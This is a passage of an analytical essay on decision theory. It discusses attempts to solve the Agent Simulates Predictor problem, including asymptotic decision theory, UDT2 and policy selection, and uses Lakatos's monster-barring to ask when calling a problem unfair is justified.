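Another participant in the exchange with Chris_Leong argued that ASP looks fair if we imagine a long sequence of such problems, in which the agent and the predictor know what happened in all the earlier ones, perhaps because they now have enough computing power to simulate them. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. Programs bet on the statements in a kind of market, and the prices serve as probabilities.

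If the agent keeps to a policy, the predictor eventually learns it from the earlier rounds, whatever the agent's source code. This is asymptotic fairness, meaning that only the policy matters as the number of rounds grows without limit.

A much simpler predictor can serve as a rough illustration. After *n* rounds in which the agent has taken one box *k* times, she estimates the chance that it will do so again as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and she fills box B if this is at least 95%. A consistent one-boxer finds box B empty for the first 18 rounds and full after that. Over 100 rounds, it earns $82 million, while a consistent two-boxer earns $100,000, however long either of them thinks. But the one-boxer does worse for the first 18 rounds, and an agent that faces the problem only once may never reach the rounds in which the predictor treats it fairly.

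Repetition also doesn't make one-boxing the better choice for every agent. If our one-boxer takes both boxes in round 19, it gets $1,001,000 but then finds an empty box for the next 19 rounds, even if it goes back to one-boxing immediately. An agent that cares about its total winnings would lose by doing this, but one that cares only about the current round would still gain $1,000.

Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help either. In a 2021 paper, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that learn by trial and error how much each action is worth. They proved that such a program can't settle on a policy unless the actions it chooses are optimal given that policy. One-boxing fails this condition in Newcomb's problem, because if an agent had settled on one-boxing, the box would be full and the agent could get $1,000 more by taking both.

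Asymptotic decision theory was an attempt to build a theory around sequences of problems. Its agents consider functions called embedders, which take any agent and return the payoff that agent would get. When the agent plugs itself into an embedder, the result must match the payoff it expects in the actual problem. In repeated ASP, a good embedder would return $1,000,000 for a program that always takes one box, so the agent has a reason to act like that program.

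The same method can fail badly in Chicken. Suppose two such agents each believe that a program that never swerves would make the other driver swerve. Each imitates that program, and they crash. Their beliefs still pass the reality check, because the embedder correctly returns a crash when they plug *themselves* in and is wrong only about the program they are imitating. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, by the LessWrong user Diffractor, calls the theory a possible candidate for conceptual progress but says that basic questions about its performance remain unsettled.

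We may not need a real sequence of problems. Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2018) argues in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* that an agent can learn by working through simpler versions of its problem in its head. A chess player who imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and makes a different move has learned from a game that never took place. The imagined game comes before the real one in "logical time", an informal notion of what depends on what in reasoning.

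The simpler versions include the same game played by agents with less time to think. Agents who know this can use tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. The same idea gives the agent in ASP a reason to one-box in every version the predictor might consider, because the predictor learns from those versions.

It also gives a way to describe UDT's mistake. Two agents that try to predict each other are each trying to be later in logical time, which can be unwise. In Chicken, for example, a driver would rather be earlier, so that the other driver has to respond to her. The agent in ASP puts itself in the position of responding by simulating the predictor.

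abramdemski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and says that he isn't interested in a formal definition, so the idea proves nothing about ASP by itself. It also inherits a difficulty from the study of repeated games. According to a result called the folk theorem, almost any outcome is possible when players meet again and again, including one where they nearly always betray each other. If every game is a repeated game, it becomes harder to say what a rational player should do in any of them.

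### Deciding before thinking too long

The other main approach lets the agent commit before it has finished calculating. Wei Dai proposed one such theory, UDT2, in a January 2011 email that he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

He started from a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents, A and B. A has 10^100 computation steps to decide, and B has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of each option, it is likely to simulate A and learn A's move. It then betrays A, because B does better by betraying whichever move A makes. Wei Dai called this "unintentional simulation", since B doesn't set out to exploit A.

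He thought A should turn itself into a program, K, that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both of them turn into K within a certain time. If B finds out that A has done this, its best option is to also turn into K in time. B's foresight then does no harm, because it gives B a reason to cooperate.

A follower of UDT2 therefore chooses which program to become and how long to think first. Its mathematical reasoning runs in the background and pauses at regular intervals. At each pause, the agent asks which program it would be best to become at that moment, and one option is to keep thinking and ask again later.

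Wei Dai wrote that he thought UDT2 solved ASP and his own two variants, but he skipped the details. In ASP, the agent would presumably become a simple one-boxer before it had worked out the predictor's forecast. The predictor could follow the agent's reasoning up to that point, so she would fill the box. This depends on the agent having sensible beliefs about the effects of becoming one program or another when it has proved very little. Wei Dai acknowledged that he hadn't worked out how to formulate the theory precisely. In the later repost he said he wasn't very happy with it, and he told Chris_Leong that it was less elegant than he had hoped.

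abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a more definite version of the idea. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. This policy is a program that specifies how to use the inductor's later, better beliefs. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and does what the policy prescribes.

In ASP, the method works if the predictor's computing power falls between these two stages. Suppose the agent chooses its policy after a thousand steps and has a billion steps in total, while the predictor has a million. The agent can eventually work out exactly what the predictor did. But the predictor can repeat the agent's first thousand steps and see which policy it chose, so a policy of one-boxing gets the million dollars. If the agent chose its policy after ten million steps, the predictor couldn't reproduce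 the choice, and the agent might already know what was in the box.

The best policy depends on how the predictor uses her forecast. If the amount in box B is $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability she gives to one-boxing, the agent should always take one box. If she fills the box whenever this probability is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time. This raises its average winnings by less than $50.

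The results are again asymptotic and aren't fully proved. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that the agent will converge on the right policy if the set of policies it considers grows slowly enough, but leaves the required growth rate for others to work out. The post also calls the method "just a dirty trick", because someone has to decide when the early stage ends, with no rule for choosing.

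The difficulty appears in counterfactual mugging, described here with the sums from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. The coin can be replaced with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd. An agent that chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit will then agree to pay, while one that chooses later may know that it has lost and refuse.

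The agent could choose its policy earlier to cover digits that are easier to calculate, but it would then rely on cruder beliefs and take longer to learn sensible policies. Richard Ngo suggested repeating the method, with a very early stage choosing how a slightly later stage would choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also lead to sillier decisions at the start. He regards the general problem as unsolvable, because nobody can say which information to ignore without already knowing a lot about it.

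This affects Wei Dai's argument that an agent could recognize problems like ASP and switch to a theory that handles them, because the agent would have to recognize ASP before it worked out the forecast. Stuart Armstrong asked whether it could look for such problems at the start and decide immediately what to do. abramdemski answered that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to detect them. The agent may still be able to switch a little later, but only if it can recognize the problem before it knows enough to be tempted to take both boxes.

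Some problems may have no such stage. The post describes someone who builds an agent and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting leaves the agent worse off, but is better than never existing. If the agent doesn't yet know that it exists when it chooses a policy, this is like ASP, and it will agree to plant. But if its axioms include the fact that it exists, it has no earlier stage to return to.

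Policy selection also appears to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever the timing. A troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as a random experiment, so a deliberate crossing is safe. According to a proof sketch in the post, the agent eventually proves that crossing is a bad idea and avoids the bridge except when experimenting. abramdemski hadn't checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted the argument.

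### Whether anyone has solved it

In 2023, Wei Dai revisited cousin_it's list of open problems and wrote that ASP was definitely still open. He thought the obvious lesson was that agents should be updateless about logical facts too, but said nobody knew how to achieve this without causing other problems. As of October 2026, no published solution seems to have won general acceptance.

More recent formal work on UDT avoids the difficulty by assuming fairness. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions. They prove that if any two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility, UDT1.1 never strictly favors a policy that involves self-modification. They argue that some such assumption seems necessary, because the environment could otherwise punish agents just for not modifying themselves.

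One of their examples of unfairness is punishing an agent for running on the wrong kind of processor. ASP comes close to this, because a follower of UDT on a slower processor couldn't finish simulating the predictor, so it might take one box and get the million. ASP may also give an agent a good reason to turn itself into a simpler program, as in UDT2. The theorem may be correct and useful without covering such cases, but an engineer who relied on it would need to check whether other parties will respond to how long her program runs.

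Attempts to solve ASP give some support to Chris_Leong's intuition that doing well on it means doing poorly elsewhere. Asymptotic decision theory can lead to crashes in Chicken, and policy selection requires an agent to commit while its beliefs are still crude. But these are drawbacks of particular methods, and nobody has proved that every method must have them. Soto argues that no rule for choosing when to commit works everywhere. This does not rule out a rule that works well on the problems an agent is likely to meet.

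The loss in ASP is avoidable, even if the problem is unfair. A program that takes one box without deliberating gets the million from the same predictor, and so would a follower of UDT that settled on one-boxing early enough for the predictor to notice. Those who call ASP unfair are right that computing time can affect the payoffs, but researchers have made progress by treating it as something the agent can control. cousin_it agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit, but kept it on his list of problems to solve.

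## When defining a class of problems excuses a failure

Wei Dai worried that calling Agent Simulates Predictor unfair could serve to justify not solving it. This can happen without bad faith. People who have worked on a theory for years tend to find its successes more interesting than its failures, and a definition of fairness can give them a respectable reason to ignore the failures.

### A standard that fits the theory

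Schwarz made a more technical version of this complaint when he refereed a paper on FDT for a philosophy journal. He later published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The draft claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here:

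- An outcome might depend on the agent's behavior in the sense that her behavior is evidence about it. EDT will then often beat FDT, and EDT's defenders will say that this is the right standard.
- It might depend on her behavior in the sense that it would be different if she acted differently. CDT's defenders accept this standard, but they say that Newcomb's problem fails it. What the agent gets also depends on what is in box B, which is outside her control.

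Yudkowsky and Soares call Newcomb's problem fair, but a two-boxer can use the same words to call it unfair. James Joyce does this by arguing that one-boxers have better options, like the ones Rachel envied. Joar Skalse points out in a comment on jaek's post that this argument assumes a particular view of when two decision problems are the same.

Schwarz grants that on one reading of "depends", FDT's followers get more in the long run on many fair problems, though not all. But he calls this reading "tailored to FDT" and says that nobody has an independent criterion by which FDT always wins. He is right that the wording doesn't settle the matter. He prefers to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of problems, no matter how they came about. By that test, he says, selfish followers of CDT generally do better, though he admits he can't prove that his test is more adequate.

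MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that winning in a class of problems one can't define is weak evidence for a theory. He adds that even with a definition, it would beg the question to say that FDT does best on the standard problems, because defenders of each theory calculate expected utility in their own way, and by that calculation their own theory recommends the best option. This charge goes a little too far. One-boxers and two-boxers agree about how much each group wins on average, and nobody needs FDT to work that out. The claim begs the question only if one treats those averages as the measure of which theory is best.

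MacAskill also collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to measure success in different ways: by utility over time, if a dilemma is repeated, in expectation, in practice, on fair problems, and in worlds other than the one the agent is in. It is hard to show that a theory fails when it has so many measures of success. If its followers do badly in practice, its defenders can point to the fair problems, and if someone finds a fair problem on which it does badly, they can point to its average utility.

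### A race for tortoises

The post about the painted rock argues that if games against LDT's followers are unfair, LDT shouldn't be eligible to compete on fair problems either, so it can't be called the best theory for those problems.

If painted rocks are eligible agents and a class of problems includes a demand game against every eligible agent, the proof with the two rocks shows that no agent does best on every problem in the class. Anyone who wants to prove that LDT is best on some class must therefore exclude certain games against rocks or against LDT's own followers.

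Leaving them out isn't arbitrary. When an agent plays its own copy, it has the same trouble Fiona had with hers. One commenter added the practical defence that people building an AI system can't get $9 by building a rock, because the opponent would respond so that the rock averaged slightly less than $5. LDT therefore does no worse in this game than anything else they could build.

This is a good defence of LDT as a choice for a single designer. But a proof that excludes agents following LDT becomes less informative as LDT becomes more popular, because the games it excludes become more common.

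### What a class of problems is good for

Defining a class of problems can be useful because it identifies what a theory is for. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who must each decide whether to pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know this about each other, nobody votes unless they were already convinced that the others would. If they all follow FDT, they all vote, because each realizes that the others are reasoning the same way. Knowing that FDT handles problems like this one is useful to someone who expects to face them, even if FDT does badly against people who hate it.

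Chris_Leong also credited such classes with leading to new theories, CDT in one case and timeless decision theory in another. This is historically doubtful, because Gibbard and Harper were defending CDT in 1976, and Yudkowsky described action-determined problems in 2010, in the same work that presented timeless decision theory. The class seems to have helped him explain what CDT could and couldn't do, which is valuable, but it didn't lead to the discovery of CDT.

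In his comment on jaek's post, Vaniver suggests another use for calling a problem unfair. No theory can do well everywhere, so we have to decide where to do badly, and calling a problem unfair is a way of deciding. He thinks it is worth doing worse in worlds that don't exist to do better in worlds that do.

Excluding a class of problems is worthwhile only if the agent won't face them, and that can depend on what kind of agent it is. jaek wasn't convinced that any problem is fair if others have the agent's source code or a copy of the agent, and objected that mind reading doesn't exist. This is reasonable for people, but by the end of the post jaek recognizes that a program's creators can run copies of it. FairBot and PrudentBot work entirely by reading other programs, and the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tournament could also read their opponents' code. Excluding such cases could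 therefore do a program serious harm, even though it would do a person very little.

Vaniver adds that any real mind reader can repeatedly exploit people who follow a theory that assumes mind reading is impossible. If they instead give mind reading even a low probability, they can learn from their losses and limit them.

Another commenter, justinpombrio, thinks that even impossible problems are worth solving, and compares them to complex numbers. Square roots of negative numbers may make no sense in the situation we are modeling, but the best method for finding a real solution to a cubic equation may still use them. For example, using the standard formula to find that *x* = 4 solves *x*³ = 15*x* + 4 requires the square root of −121. Similarly, studying a predictor nobody will ever meet could lead us to a better theory for dealing with real people. This is a reason to keep studying such problems,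 whether or not we count them when scoring decision theories.

### The hollow cube

So there are good reasons to define a class of problems, but people can also use a class to protect a theory. A well-known study of how mathematicians deal with counterexamples helps to tell these apart. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a teacher and pupils discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. They notice that if *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube, for instance, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that this is true of every polyhedron:

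1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so *V* − *E* + *F* should be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until the flat figure consists of triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

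A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Another pupil, Delta, calls this a "monster" rather than a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. Alpha responds with two pyramids joined along an edge, which give 3, and Delta adds a clause to his definition to exclude them. When Alpha brings up a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 0, Delta adds another clause.

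Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, so that nobody would need to investigate the subject again. According to Lakatos, the mathematician Richard Baltzer actually proposed something like this in 1860.

The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring and rejects it because each new definition is ad hoc. In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the next part of Lakatos's article, a pupil called Beta tries to keep what is good in the method. He wants to find out where the formula holds, without rescuing it by a linguistic trick. He first lists exceptions, such as solids with cavities or tunnels. The teacher asks how he knows the list is complete. Beta then restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher replies that some of these could still be exceptions, and that Beta may have excluded many other solids that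 satisfy the formula. He also complains that Beta has forgotten the proof.

Lakatos's own remedy is to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem that this step works. For the hollow cube, the proof fails at the first step, because cutting a face out of either surface doesn't let us stretch the whole thing flat. The theorem should therefore cover only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. This condition also rules out the picture frame, even if nobody has thought of that example yet, whereas Delta could exclude each monster only after it appeared.

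### Monsters in decision theory

The optimality theorem for the version of UDT based on provability logic has a condition of this kind, namely that agents who take the same action provably get the same outcome. Roughly, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a rival theory's follower takes some action and gets a payoff of *u*.
2. Anyone else who takes that action also gets *u*.
3. If UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove this, its follower can find an action that pays at least *u*.

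The alphabetizer's reward fails at the second step, so excluding it is no more suspicious than excluding the hollow cube. The theorem is false without the condition, and the condition would be the same if UDT's followers got the reward instead.

The claim that FDT is best on fair problems is different because nobody has proved it. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they haven't been able to construct an "intuitively fair" dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival. Without a proof, there is no faulty step to identify, and the word "intuitively" gives them some of Delta's freedom. "Act differently from Fiona" fits their definition of a fair problem, but Fiona loses, so they call it intuitively unfair to her. Unlike Delta, they present this as an obstacle they haven't overcome. They also accept that FDT's odd recommendations might lead someone to expect it to fail a fair test nobody has thought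 of yet.

Schwarz proposes a case that might be such a test. A woman is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make her miserable. Her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that she have children. A CDT follower in her place has none and is much happier.

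The agent's happiness depends only on what she does, so the problem looks fair. A defender of FDT could reply as Yudkowsky and Soares do for Fiona, by changing the comparison. If the CDT follower's father had also followed CDT, he would have had no children, and she would probably not exist. The FDT follower is worse off if both women have the same kind of father, but better off by her own values if each woman's father shares her theory. Requiring that the outcome depend only on the agent's behavior doesn't settle which comparison to make. If FDT's defenders choose the second one only because FDT wins it, they are excluding a counterexample to protect their theory.

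A class that looks like an excuse can still turn out to be important. The pupils in Lakatos's dialogue eventually call a polyhedron "Eulerian" if it satisfies Euler's formula, a definition Alpha had suggested as a joke. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that this definition picked out a class worth naming, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. Someone may find a similar description of the problems on which FDT does best, but until then it is fair to ask its defenders for one.

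### Four tests

Lakatos doesn't offer a checklist for classes of decision problems, and neither do FDT's defenders or critics, but their arguments suggest four questions:

1. Can we tell whether a problem belongs to the class without knowing who wins it? Alpha's joke definition fails this test.
2. Did someone fix the class before knowing the results? A late definition isn't necessarily bad, since mathematicians often discover the right condition by studying a counterexample. But it deserves a closer look.
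3. Would any theory that won an excluded problem lose at least as much elsewhere? Suppose one person pays $100 to alphabetizers and another pays $100 to everyone else. If both are equally common, every theory wins one payment and misses the other, so leaving out both people doesn't change the ranking. Leaving out only one of them does.
4. Do the theory's defenders still report its losses outside the class?

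| | Defined without knowing who wins? | Fixed before the results? | Would winning cost as much elsewhere? | Losses still reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-determined problems, for CDT | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's fair problems, for FDT | Partly | No | Not always | Yes |
| The three formal classes, for UDT | Yes | Only the game trees | Unknown | Yes |
| Leaving out Agent Simulates Predictor | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes |

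CDT's class does badly on the third test. Scoring theories only on action-determined problems leaves out Newcomb's problem, where FDT's followers average $979,000 more than CDT's. FDT's followers do no worse on the remaining problems, because FDT gives the same advice as CDT when an agent's act is linked only to the things it causes. Using the class to hide CDT's loss would be making an excuse, but Gibbard, Harper and Lewis acknowledged the loss.

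Yudkowsky and Soares's class gets a mixed result on the same test. It excludes the mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the mind reader is never wrong, and an agent will meet both the mind reader and Newcomb's predictor once. One-boxers average $990,000, while two-boxers average $11,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,011,000, so a follower of UDT who knew about both meetings in advance would become a two-boxer. If agents met Newcomb's predictor twice for each meeting with the mind reader, one-boxers would average $1,980,000 and two-boxers $1,022,000. Whether excluding the mind reader is harmless depends on how common mind readers are, which we can't learn from the definition of a fair problem.

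The formal classes do best overall. Game theorists were using trees long before anyone proposed UDT, so nobody can have designed them to make UDT look good. cousin_it developed the other two classes along with the theory, but their definitions don't refer to its successes. He has also said openly that they leave out Agent Simulates Predictor, and invited Chris_Leong to find a better class.

Leaving out Agent Simulates Predictor is harder to judge. The reason for excluding it is that payoffs can depend on how long an agent computes, which can be stated without reference to UDT. But people had known since 2010 that UDT loses on this problem, and nobody has shown that a theory that wins on it must lose as much elsewhere. A theorist who needs to exclude the problem to prove a theorem can do so without settling whether that tradeoff exists. But nobody can yet justify abandoning the problem on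 the grounds that no theory could do better, since the main way to find out is to keep looking for one that does.
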